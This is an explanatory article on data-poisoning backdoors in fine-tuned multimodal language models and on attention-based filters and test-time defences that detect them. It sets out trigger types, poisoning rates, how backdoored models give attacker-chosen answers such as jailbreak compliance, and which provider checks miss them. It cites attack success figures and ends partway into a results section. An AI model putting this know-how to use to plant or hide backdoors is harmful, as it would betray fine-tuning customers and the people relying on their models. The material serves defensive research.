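# Backdoors planted through fine-tuning data in multimodal models, and how attention patterns expose the poisoned samples

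## Multimodal models, fine-tuning services and backdoors

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. A user can give it a photograph, chart or scan and a question, and it answers in text. Companies fine-tune these models for narrower jobs, such as spotting defects on an assembly line, by training them further on examples of the job. Several large providers sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, and the customer supplies the examples.

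Anyone who can slip altered examples into the fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor, a learned link between a trigger, such as a small mark in the image, and an output the attacker chose. The fine-tuned model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary testing tends to miss the link. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find the altered examples using the model's attention, the weights that set how much each part of an input contributes to the answer. Their methods don't need a description of the trigger or examples already marked as bad.

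### From an image to the first word of an answer

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran many of the experiments in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* on LLaVA-1.5, an openly available MLLM in which the path of an image is easy to follow. One of their datasets is ScienceQA, a collection of illustrated science questions. In a typical item, the model is given a map and asked which country is highlighted. Options A to D are Saint Lucia, Jamaica, Haiti and Cuba, and the model is instructed to reply with only the letter.

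LLaVA-1.5 first passes an image to a vision encoder, a separate network that divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 squares and produces one vector (a list of numbers) per square. A small connecting network then converts each vector into the form in which the language model represents words, giving 576 image tokens. Each token still corresponds to one square, so a researcher can colour the image according to how much attention each square gets. Other multimodal models often compress the image tokens, as Rong and colleagues point out, so their tokens correspond less closely to individual squares.

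Text also becomes tokens, each a word or a piece of one. The language model receives a single sequence of system instructions, image tokens and the user's question. The system instructions are the same in every sample and consist of a preamble that sets the model's role, plus the markers that separate speakers' turns. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) bases its detection method on this division of the input.

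The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head updates a token by mixing in information from the tokens before it. The head computes a score sᵢ for every token i that it can draw on, and converts the scores into attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the head blends information from the three tokens in those proportions.

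The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 separate sets of attention weights at every step. One head may put nearly all its weight on the system instructions while its neighbour spreads weight over the map. Rong and colleagues average the heads within a layer, while Liu and colleagues keep them separate.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one as the first token of the answer. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process to generate the next one.

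Both groups take their measurements at the first generated token. This is a natural place to look because the step that produces it can draw on the whole input, whereas an image token cannot draw on the question that comes after it. From the second token on, some of the attention goes to words the model has just written, which leaves less for the input. Every sample also has exactly one first token, however long the answer is, which makes samples easy to compare. That token is often important to the answer as well. In the map question it is the entire answer, and a model that is about to produce an attacker's phrase has to start the phrase there.

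An attention weight measures how much information a head takes from a token, but not how the model then uses that information. An odd pattern of weights can therefore suggest a backdoor but does not prove that one exists.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the services that offer them

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. For a multimodal model, each training sample consists of an image, a question and the desired answer, which the training software treats as correct. The software computes a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce it.

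Adjusting all the parameters of a model that has billions of them is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains small matrices whose product it adds to them. For example, LoRA might replace a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096. A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in W. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. The small matrices are still large enough to hold a backdoor. Rong and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, and their attacks worked.

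In fine-tuning-as-a-service (FTaaS), the customer uploads the training data, and the provider trains and hosts the adapted model. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, for example, the customer puts a file of examples in cloud storage, picks a base model (Gemini 3.5 Flash in some of the sample code), sets a few options or keeps the defaults, and starts the job. When the job finishes, the customer gets an address for sending requests to the model.

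Three large providers document fine-tuning on images, but as of late 2026 one of them, OpenAI, is phasing it out. Its *Vision fine-tuning* guide lists only one model that accepts images, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped letting newcomers create fine-tuning jobs. Active existing customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, and on 14 January the company will shut down that GPT-4o snapshot and its fine-tuned versions.

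Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own platform, Foundry, and has extended training on the same snapshot for current customers, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Google has the broadest offer, with Gemini models that can be tuned on text, images, audio, video and documents. Google Cloud allows up to 30 images in one training example, according to its *Image tuning* page.

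What the providers say they check varies:

| Provider | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scans images and leaves out those that contain people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) | Tests the model in 13 categories of harmful output and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail |
| Microsoft | Skips images with people, faces or CAPTCHAs; fails the job if the data contains harmful content above a set severity | Tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it |
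| Google | No content check in the Gemini tuning overview or the image-tuning instructions | Optional evaluation, on measures that the customer picks |

The Microsoft entries rest partly on older documentation. Microsoft described the skipped images in a July 2025 troubleshooting page. It names violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm as the harm categories for training data. OpenAI adds in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* that it monitors how customers use their fine-tuned models.

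One Google document, a security paper by Google Cloud (2025), does mention poisoned data. It says that Google removes such data from Gemini's own training data. For customers' data, it suggests tools that customers can run themselves, including a scanner for sensitive information and a set of data quality checks. This largely leaves customers to search for poison in the datasets they upload. Providers may well run unpublished checks, but the published ones target harmful or private content, and a backdoor trigger doesn't have to be either.

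### A harmless backdoor

In their standard attack, Rong and colleagues place a small black square at the centre of a training image and replace the correct answer with the phrase "Backdoor Attack!". The square's side is one sixteenth of the image's shorter side, so on a square image in LLaVA-1.5 it touches four of the 576 image tokens. By default, they do this to one training sample in ten.

A model fine-tuned on the mixture still names the highlighted country when it gets the ordinary map, but will very probably answer "Backdoor Attack!" when the same map has the black square. A real attacker would pick a less conspicuous phrase, perhaps "no defect found" for a model that inspects machine parts. The trigger could also be a faint pattern over the whole image or words in the question.

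The checks in the table would not flag this poisoned map, because it shows no person or CAPTCHA and the target phrase is not hateful, sexual or violent. The tests after training would also miss the backdoor unless a test image happened to have a black square in the right place. Without that trigger, the backdoor stays inactive and the model's scores look like those of any other fine-tuned model.

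### How researchers score attacks and filters

Clean performance (CP) and attack success rate (ASR) describe the trained model. Suppose the model answers correctly for 180 of 200 test images. Its CP is 90%. If a researcher then adds the trigger to all 200 images and the model gives the attacker's phrase for 190 of them, its ASR is 95%. An effective backdoor has a high ASR and a CP close to that of a model trained on clean data. For image captions, where no single answer is right, Rong and colleagues measure CP with CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote.

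A filter needs measures of its own. Suppose that a training set has 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned (a poisoning rate of 10%), and that a filter flags 110 samples as suspicious:

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Kept | 10 | 880 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, here 90/110 or about 82%. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter caught, here 90/100 or 90%. Flagging more samples can raise recall but lower precision, and a filter that flagged everything would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is about 86% here and drops sharply if either precision or recall is low.

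The filter's two kinds of error affect the customer differently. Removing 20 clean samples by mistake leaves the customer with slightly less training data. The 10 poisoned samples that the filter missed make up 1.1% of the remaining set. F1 doesn't measure whether that is enough to implant the backdoor, so a researcher has to train on the filtered data and measure ASR again to find out.

### Entropy and Gaussian mixtures

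A filter that works from attention has to boil hundreds of weights down to something it can compare across samples. One candidate is Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of proportions is spread. For proportions p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The weights on the image tokens add up to less than 1 because some attention goes to the text, so they need to be rescaled to sum to 1 before the entropy is calculated. For an image of four tokens, the maximum entropy is ln 4, about 1.39, when each token has a quarter of the image attention. The entropy falls to 0.94 if one token has 70% and the others 10% each, to 0.17 if one has 97% and the others 1% each, and to zero if one has all of it. With 576 tokens, the maximum is ln 576, about 6.36.

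A trigger that pulls the image attention onto itself, which Rong and colleagues call attention collapse, would therefore produce low entropy. However, entropy doesn't measure where the attention falls. It can be exactly the same whether attention concentrates on a black square or on the one small island that the question is about.

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) can draw the line between low and normal values without labelled samples. It describes the data as a sum of bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the samples. The fitting software starts with a guess at the curves. It then calculates the probability that each sample belongs to each curve, recalculates the curves from those probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the curves barely change.

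Suppose that the fit to 1,000 entropy values yields two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. One is centred at 5.5 and covers 90% of the samples, and the other is centred at 3.5 and covers 10%. A sample with an entropy of 4.3 is nearer to the lower centre, but the model gives it only a 58% probability of belonging to the lower group, because the upper group is nine times as large and some of its samples also fall in that range.

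Fitting two bell curves to the entropy values divides the samples into two groups, even when nobody has tampered with the data. The fit doesn't show which group is poisoned, so someone has to assume it is the low-entropy one.

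## How poisoned training samples implant a backdoor

One obvious way for poisoned samples to get into a fine-tuning dataset is through an outside contributor. Suppose a manufacturer wants a model that inspects machine parts and asks its suppliers for training photographs. A supplier with faulty parts to sell could send photographs that carry a trigger and the answer "no defect found". The manufacturer uploads the collection in good faith, the provider trains the model on it, and the supplier's faulty parts then pass inspection if they carry the trigger. This harms the manufacturer and anyone who uses its products.

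The attacker can also be the customer. A company could poison its own dataset, have the provider train a model on it, and then sell an inspection service that runs on the model. The backdoor would harm the people who buy the service, while the provider would unknowingly host the backdoored model. Rong and colleagues mean both routes when they warn about datasets from users or crowdsourcing.

The parties differ in what they can see and change:

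| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Its own samples | The images, questions and answers it sends in |
| Customer | The whole dataset and the finished model's answers | The whole dataset and a few training options |
| Provider | The dataset, the model's parameters and its attention weights | The training procedure and the choice of samples to train on |

Attackers who contribute training data or use a hosted fine-tuning service don't need to see the model's parameters. Some other attacks on image models need the parameters to calculate how each pixel affects the output, but anyone can paste a black square into a photograph. For this reason, Rong and colleagues consider patch triggers like this a practical threat to fine-tuning services. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on multimodal models, calls attackers who can only add samples "data-level"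 and those who control the training itself "training-level". Contributors and customers of a hosted service are both data-level attackers.

It is less clear how easily an outsider could get samples into a real dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that companies often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of planting text on the public web.

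The provider has the model and the data but doesn't know what the trigger looks like or which samples contain it. Two of the published filters, BYE and TCAP, work within those limits. EVO-Detect, the filter from *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), assumes the provider also has a small pool of clean samples and another of harmlessly altered ones.

### The loss on a mixed dataset

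For an image I, a question x and a desired answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss on one training sample is

ℓ(I, x, y) = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | I, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the desired answer, given the image, the question and the answer so far. Training lowers the average of ℓ over the whole dataset. If a share r of the samples is poisoned, the average is

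L = (1 − r) · L_clean + r · L_poison

where L_clean and L_poison are the average losses of the two groups, which the training software doesn't tell apart.

Liu and colleagues write the objective as an unweighted sum, L_clean + L_poison, as does *BackdoorVLM* for data-level attacks. Taken literally, this sum would give the poisoned tenth of a dataset as much weight as the other nine tenths. But when the software draws evenly from the pooled samples, each sample counts equally, so the version with r applies.

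In the ScienceQA map example, suppose that before fine-tuning the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.9 on ordinary maps, and gives "Backdoor" a probability of 0.0001 on maps with the black square. If we count only the first token of the answer, the loss is about 0.11 on an ordinary map and 9.2 on a poisoned one. With r at 10%, the poisoned maps account for about 91% of L, so most of the loss that training can remove comes from them.

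Training could lower L somewhat by making "Backdoor" more likely on every map. A model that ignored the square could do no better than give "Backdoor" a 10% probability and the correct letter 90% on all maps, which leaves L at about 0.33. A model that uses the square can give nearly all the probability to the correct letter on ordinary maps and to "Backdoor" on marked ones. That brings L close to zero, so training favours the link between the square and the phrase.

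The square is also the easiest feature for the model to link to the phrase, because it is the only one that all the poisoned samples share and the clean samples lack. The poisoned samples' maps, questions and original answers vary. The clean samples help hide the backdoor. If "Backdoor" becomes more likely on an unmarked map, L_clean rises, and later training steps push the probability back down. A customer who adds more good data therefore helps preserve the normal behaviour that hides the attack.

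Attackers who control training can also rewrite the loss. TrojVLM, an attack from 2024, inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise normal answer. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), it adds a term to the loss that keeps the rest of the answer coherent and faithful to the image. A successor, VLOOD, doesn't need the model's original training data. Other early attacks only needed to alter training samples. VL-Trojan searched for an effective combination of image and text triggers, and Shadowcast used subtly altered images to make a model mistake one concept for another.

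Attacks on training are still a fairly small part of the research on attacking multimodal models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works, of which 11 target training. Most of the others concern manipulated inputs to a trained model.

### Kinds of trigger

The papers on the three filters take most of their triggers from older research on image classifiers and text models. For a filter, the important differences between triggers are which part of the input they change and how far the change spreads.

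| Trigger | Part of the input | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Small region of the image | A fixed pattern, such as a black square or a checkerboard, covers one spot |
| Blend | Whole image | A faint second picture shows through the original |
| SIG | Whole image | Faint, regular waves run across the pixels |
| WaNet | Whole image | The image is slightly warped, with nothing added to it |
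| FTrojan | Whole image | Some of the image's finer frequency components change |
| Text prefix | Question | A fixed word or phrase appears |
| HiddenKiller | Question | The sentence takes on a particular structure, with no fixed word |
| Dual | Image and question | An image trigger and a text trigger appear together |

BadNet, a black square at the centre of the image, is the only patch trigger in the table. Rong and colleagues also try a randomly placed square and a checkerboard texture. In each case, the evidence of the trigger is in a few image tokens.

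Blend, SIG, WaNet and FTrojan are global triggers, which spread over the whole image. An image can be described as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse ones that form large shapes to fine ones that form edges and texture. FTrojan changes the strength of some medium and fine patterns, to which human vision is less sensitive. Someone looking through the training images could easily spot a black square but would probably miss this change.

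Text triggers leave the image unchanged. Liu and colleagues use a text prefix, "Hello!", placed before the question. Huang and colleagues also call their trigger a text prefix, but they put it after the prompt, so the two groups aren't testing quite the same attack. HiddenKiller is harder to find by searching the text, because two poisoned questions may share no words.

In a dual backdoor, the image and text parts of the trigger have to appear together. Huang and colleagues optimise the two parts jointly, with the constraint that either part alone leaves the model's answer normal. A tester who tried a suspicious phrase with ordinary images would therefore see nothing wrong. The constraint matters because models don't automatically learn to require both parts. *BackdoorVLM* reports that when a trigger combines text and image, the text usually dominates the link the model learns.

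### How well the attacks work with plenty of poison

The filter papers test their defences against strong attacks. Rong and colleagues use their black-square attack at the default poisoning rate of 10%. They fine-tune two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, for three passes over the data, so each model sees each poisoned sample three times. Without a defence, they get these results:

| Dataset | Task | Poisoned samples | LLaVA-1.5: CP / ASR | InternVL2.5: CP / ASR |
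|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Science questions | About 620 | 91.7 / 97.3% | 91.5 / 97.1% |
| IconQA | Questions about diagrams | 1,000 | 80.5 / 87.9% | 90.0 / 92.1% |
| Flickr30k | Photo captions | 1,000 | 71.0 / 82.8% | 48.6 / 76.6% |
| RSVQA | Questions about satellite images | 1,000 | 72.0 / 99.9% | 65.2 / 99.8% |

CP is the CIDEr score for Flickr30k and the percentage of correct answers for the other datasets. ASR ranges from 76.6% to 99.9% and is lowest for captioning on both models.

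The backdoor lowers the models' accuracy only slightly. On RSVQA, Rong and colleagues' filter finds more than 99% of the poisoned samples with either model, and retraining on the remaining samples raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The attacks also work with fewer poisoned samples. As a baseline, Rong and colleagues discard a random fifth of the training samples, which should leave about 500 of the 620 poisoned ones in ScienceQA. ASR falls only from 97.3% to 97.1% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 97.1% to 93.4% on InternVL2.5.

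Other triggers are about as effective. Liu and colleagues use Blend at the same poisoning rate and get an ASR of 85.3% to 100% across three models and five datasets without a defence. Huang and colleagues compare six attacks on ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5. The patch, the two text triggers and the dual trigger all reach 100% on both models. Blend reaches 97.0% on Qwen3-VL and 89.6% on InternVL2.5, and WaNet reaches 96.4% and 91.0%.

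These conditions favour the attacker. A contributor who supplied a tenth of a company's data would be unusually influential. In the experiments by Rong and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, every poisoned sample also has the same conspicuous answer, which is easy for a model to learn. Attackers who want something subtler, or who can insert fewer samples, may do worse.

### How few poisoned samples are enough

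*BackdoorVLM* tests both possibilities. It starts with about 20,000 clean samples of captions, questions and dialogues, and uses a poisoning rate of about 1%, or around 200 samples. By default, it trains all the parameters of two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, which have about 7 billion each.

The benchmark covers five goals an attacker might have. In targeted refusal, the model replies to triggered inputs with a fixed refusal. In malicious injection, it answers normally and then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement. A jailbreak makes it comply with harmful requests. Concept substitution makes it mistake one thing for another in an otherwise fluent answer, and perceptual hijack makes it describe the attacker's chosen image instead of the input image.

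The table shows ASR for three of the 12 attacks, with LLaVA-1.5 first and Qwen2.5-VL second:

| Goal | Text trigger | Image patch | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100 / 99.9% | 0 / 5.2% | 97.3 / 64.3% |
| Malicious injection | 100 / 100% | 0 / 0% | 93.5 / 29.9% |
| Jailbreak | 99.7 / 100% | 32.3 / 37.2% | 95.4 / 69.0% |
| Concept substitution | 73.0 / 77.5% | 17.1 / 19.9% | 70.2 / 36.3% |
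| Perceptual hijack | 98.4 / 99.0% | 0.6 / 3.0% | 93.8 / 72.2% |

The text trigger works almost every time for four of the five goals. The patch mostly fails. Even its 32.3% for jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5 is below the 35.6% of harmful requests that the model complied with before poisoning. Blend falls in between and is much more effective on LLaVA-1.5 than on Qwen2.5-VL.

The patch results look very different from the 97% that Rong and colleagues got on ScienceQA with the same LLaVA model. The lower poisoning rate is a likely reason, but Rong and colleagues also used LoRA and trained each model on a single task, while the benchmark trains all the parameters on a mixture of tasks. An experiment that varied only the number of patched images would be needed to tell how many it takes to implant the backdoor.

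When a model fails to learn the trigger, it can also give the attacker's answer on inputs without it, as happens with concept substitution. After training on patched images, LLaVA-1.5 makes the attacker's substitution for 17.1% of inputs with the patch and 11.2% of those without it, compared with 0% before training. The model seems to have learned part of the wrong answer without learning when to give it. Similarly, in the map example, a model that ignores the square has to assign some probability to "Backdoor" everywhere. With the text trigger, the substitution occurs only when the trigger is present.

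A model's ordinary performance does not reveal whether an attack has worked. After different attacks on LLaVA-1.5, caption scores range only from 125.6 to 126.8 and visual question-answering scores from 75.1 to 75.3, even though the attacks' success rates range from 0% to 100%.

A percentage may also be the wrong measure of how much poison an attack needs. Souly and colleagues tested this by training text models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They ran each configuration three times and added some runs with more or less clean text, for a total of 72 models.

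They measured the backdoor by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which rises sharply when a model writes gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

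They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hosted service does. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available text model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned samples largely determined the ASR, and adding clean data made little difference. They repeated some of these experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through the public fine-tuning interface, with the same access as any other customer. In each dataset, however, they matched the poisoned samples with an equal number of harmful requests that had no trigger and ended in a refusal. These pairs make it easy for a model to learn that the trigger determines whether to comply, and an attacker contributing to someone else's dataset couldn't rely on it containing them.

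In further tests, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained text model with 6.9 billion parameters so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger. When they packed many poisoned samples into the same batch (the group of samples behind one update of the parameters), the model needed more of them in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor. Clean samples in between would then do little to prevent it, which plausibly explains why the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Clean training afterwards did weaken the backdoor, but slowly.

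None of these models takes images, so the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to visual triggers such as a black square in a photograph. The *BackdoorVLM* results suggest that the number needed depends heavily on the trigger, since roughly 200 samples were more than enough for a word in the question but far too few for a patch. If the number of poisoned samples also matters more than their share of the data in multimodal fine-tuning, a large dataset offers little protection. An attacker who needed 250 samples would have to supply 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.25% of one of 100,000, and a filter would have to find the same 250 among ten times as many samples.

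### Backdoor infection

An attacker may be able to create an image trigger without poisoning any training images. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call backdoor infection. The attacker takes a multimodal model that already has a text backdoor and alters an image so that it activates the same backdoor, without changing the model or including a trigger in the question.

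The attack works because the language model receives image tokens and word tokens as vectors of the same kind. In Wang and colleagues' example, the trigger word "OpenAI" in a question makes a backdoored model reply "Stupid". When a user shows the model a picture of cats and asks "What are those?", it should answer "two cats". The attacker looks for a small change to the picture that makes one of its image tokens match the vector for "OpenAI". If the search succeeds, the language model receives the trigger word's vector from the picture and replies "Stupid".

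This account simplifies by assuming that the vector has the same effect wherever it appears in the sequence. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that infection works on several model families, including LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma. They say it raised the ASR by up to 330% on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Since an ASR can't exceed 100%, the rate before that increase must have been below 25%.

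They present infection as a way around the difficulty of planting a backdoor through images. They attribute this difficulty partly to the image encoder, which developers usually leave unchanged during fine-tuning. The benchmark results with small patches suggest that images are the harder route. However, *BackdoorVLM* also finds that training almost any major component of a model can implant a backdoor, so leaving the encoder unchanged does not prevent one.

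Infection requires much more knowledge than poisoning. The attacker must know the text trigger and have the model's parameters to calculate how to change the image. An outsider who can only send requests to a hosted model has neither, so the attack is more dangerous when the model's parameters are public or someone inside the provider is involved.

Filtering the training data can't catch the altered image, because the image first appears after training. But removing enough of the poisoned text samples from the training set would prevent the original backdoor and with it the infection. So a provider would have to look for them even if it was mainly worried about image triggers.

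## What a trigger does to the model's attention

Rong and colleagues found that, in backdoored models, the black square trigger moves the first generated token's attention away from the relevant objects and onto the patch. They built their filter, BYE (Believe Your Eyes), on this attention collapse.

For anyone who relies on such a filter, it matters whether the collapse causes the attacker's answer or only accompanies it. If it is a side effect, an attacker may find a way to suppress it, but if a backdoor can't work without the collapse, every attacker leaves this evidence.

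### How attention collapse shows up

To draw an attention map for LLaVA-1.5, Rong and colleagues average the weight on each image token over the 32 heads in a layer:

mₜ = (1/32) Σₕ aₕₜ

Here aₕₜ is the weight that head h gives to image token t. Each layer yields one number per image token, and a heat map over the image shows these numbers.

On a clean image, attention maps show attention spread over the parts that matter for the question, with a similar pattern from layer to layer. On an image with a trigger patch, attention shifts progressively towards the patch. This happens only in some layers, so BYE selects which layers to use before it scores a sample by its attention entropy.

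Averaging attention across heads hides differences between them. If one head in a layer puts 64% of its attention on a trigger token and the other 31 put 0.1% each on it, the average is 2.1%, and the map looks the same as it would if all 32 heads put 2.1% on the token. A map shows where attention falls within the image, but it is hard to tell from the map how much of the layer's total attention goes to the image, since a layer that gives the image 5% of its attention can produce the same pattern as one that gives it 50%.

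Using a model's internal response to find triggers predates multimodal models. Rong and colleagues cite SentiNet, a 2020 defence for image classifiers by Edward Chou, Florian Tramèr and Giancarlo Pellegrino. It uses a saliency map, which marks the regions that most influence the classifier's output, to pick out suspicious regions. It then overlays these regions on other images to decide whether they are triggers. BYE judges a sample from its attention pattern alone, without an overlay step, so it depends more heavily on that pattern being a reliable sign of a backdoor.

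In a model like LLaVA-1.5, information can get from an image token to the token being generated only through attention, either directly or through other tokens. A backdoor with an image trigger therefore has to use attention, but it is uncertain whether the trigger must receive an unusually large amount of it or whether a small weight would be enough.

### Deleting the tokens that get the most attention

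*PurMM*, a 2026 conference paper by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, looks at the layers more closely. Its attention maps for clean and patched images look alike in the early layers, where attention is fairly broad. In the deeper layers, the trigger dominates the model's attention, which the paper calls attention hijacking. This confirmation of attention collapse isn't fully independent, because Xuankun Rong is first author on the BYE paper and a joint first author on this one.

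They suggest that the split between layers explains why a backdoored model still performs well on clean images, because the early layers continue to extract ordinary visual features. A simpler explanation is that the model calculates its attention afresh for every input, and a clean image has no trigger to attend to.

PurMM is a test-time defence, which means that it treats the images users send to a finished model, not the training data. It works as follows:

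1. It runs the model on the image and question, and averages the attention weights over the heads in each layer.
2. For each image token, it calculates the average weight that the token gets from itself and all later tokens. BYE uses only the attention from the first generated token.
3. In each layer, it groups the image tokens by this average with K-means, a standard clustering method, and marks the group with the highest mean as suspect.
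4. It pools the suspects from all layers, but keeps only those that lie within a 3 × 3 block of squares centred on a suspect from the deeper half of the model (layers 17 to 32 in LLaVA-1.5).
5. It sets the vectors of the remaining suspects to zero and has the model answer again.

The fourth step drops tokens that stand out only in early layers and are not close to any suspect token from a deeper layer. Jiang and colleagues added it because the pooled list contains many tokens unrelated to the trigger.

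They tested PurMM on much the same attack as Rong and colleagues used, but with a fixed refusal as the target answer:

| Model | Dataset | CP before → after | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 87.3 → 84.6 | 99.6 → 0.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 82.3 → 80.1 | 84.4 → 4.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 71.2 → 66.2 | 83.0 → 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 97.9 → 90.3 | 97.5 → 8.5% |
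| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 97.2 → 93.9 | 93.1 → 31.5% |
| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 47.8 → 46.2 | 85.5 → 27.3% |

The defence nearly eliminates the backdoor in LLaVA-1.5, but in InternVL2.5 the trigger still works on almost a third of the IconQA images and more than a quarter of the photographs.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the model answers correctly after the trigger tokens are removed. On triggered ScienceQA images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rises from 0.4% to 83.9%, close to its 84.6% on clean images processed with PurMM. Accuracy on IconQA rises from 11.1% to 72.6%, and the caption score on Flickr30k rises from 11.2 to 65.4. Without the fourth step, which narrows the list of suspect tokens, the results are 75.8% on ScienceQA, 67.4% on IconQA and 47.5 on Flickr30k. The step helps most with captions, which draw on more of the image.

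PurMM also works against some other local triggers on ScienceQA. After treatment, the attack success rate is 5.8% for a logo, 2.9% for two squares and 3.6% for three squares in random places.

These results show that attention is a good guide to where a patch trigger is. They are weaker evidence that attention causes the backdoor to fire, because zeroing the trigger's tokens has much the same effect as painting over the black square. Either change would remove the attacker's answer even if the square had not received unusual attention.

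As a control, Jiang and colleagues zeroed a random 20% of the image tokens, and LLaVA-1.5's ASR on ScienceQA fell only from 99.6% to 99.2%. So the backdoor doesn't break just because tokens are missing. However, the square touches only about four tokens, and the chance that a random 20% includes all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The control therefore left at least part of the square in place in nearly every image.

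### Changing attention while the trigger stays

A better test leaves the trigger in the image and changes only the attention. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, ran such a test on a backdoored LLaVA model. They flattened the attention from the output tokens to the image by blending it with a uniform distribution. If wᵢ is the weight on image token i and w̄ is the mean over all image tokens, the new weight is in effect

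wᵢ′ = (1 − λ) wᵢ + λ w̄

With λ at 0, nothing changes. With λ at 1, every image token gets the same weight.

ASR fell quickly as λ increased, and at λ = 1 the backdoor stopped working, even though the trigger was still in the image. Changing the pixels had much less effect. In the paper's main experiments on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, ASR stayed at 98% or more for all six attacks after the image was blurred.

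This is the most direct evidence in either paper that the backdoor depends on selective attention. Partial flattening reduces the weight on the trigger but leaves it readable, and that alone weakens the attack. But a model also needs selective attention for ordinary questions, such as finding the highlighted island on a map. To show that the backdoor depends on an *abnormal* concentration of attention, one would also want the model's clean accuracy at each value of λ. If accuracy fell as fast as the attack weakened, the flattening would show only that the model needs to attend to particular parts of the image to use them.

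### CleanSight and the balance between image and text

Zhang and colleagues describe an anomaly they call attention stealing, which differs from attention collapse. In the middle layers of an ordinary multimodal model, image tokens usually get much less attention than text tokens. On triggered inputs, attention to the image rises sharply and attention to the question falls. Collapse is instead a change in how attention is distributed within the image, so a trigger could in principle cause either one without the other. Liu and colleagues base their filter, TCAP, on a similar idea but also include the system instructions.

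Zhang and colleagues turned their observation into a test-time defence called CleanSight. For each head h in layer l, it calculates the ratio

S = (attention to the image tokens) / (attention to the question tokens)

at the token being generated. For LLaVA-1.5 it uses layers 10 to 12, which gives 96 ratios per input. CleanSight compares each ratio with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over 200 clean inputs, and combines the differences into one score:

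d = √( Σ ((S − μ) / σ)² )

It flags an input whose score exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean scores. For flagged inputs, it finds every image token that receives an attention weight above a set threshold τ from any head in layer 12, and blocks attention to those tokens in all later layers and for the rest of the answer.

Zhang and colleagues found that separate ratios for each head distinguish triggered from clean inputs more reliably across layers than a version averaged over heads.

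The choice of layers comes from earlier research on how models combine images and text. Researchers disabled attention between the image and the text in one part of the model at a time and measured how much worse the answers became, as the supplement to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* explains. In LLaVA-1.5, the image starts to influence the text noticeably at about layer 10, and the effect is strongest between layers 12 and 14.

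In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained only LLaVA-1.5's connecting network, on 3,000 samples of which half were poisoned. The results on VQAv2 were:

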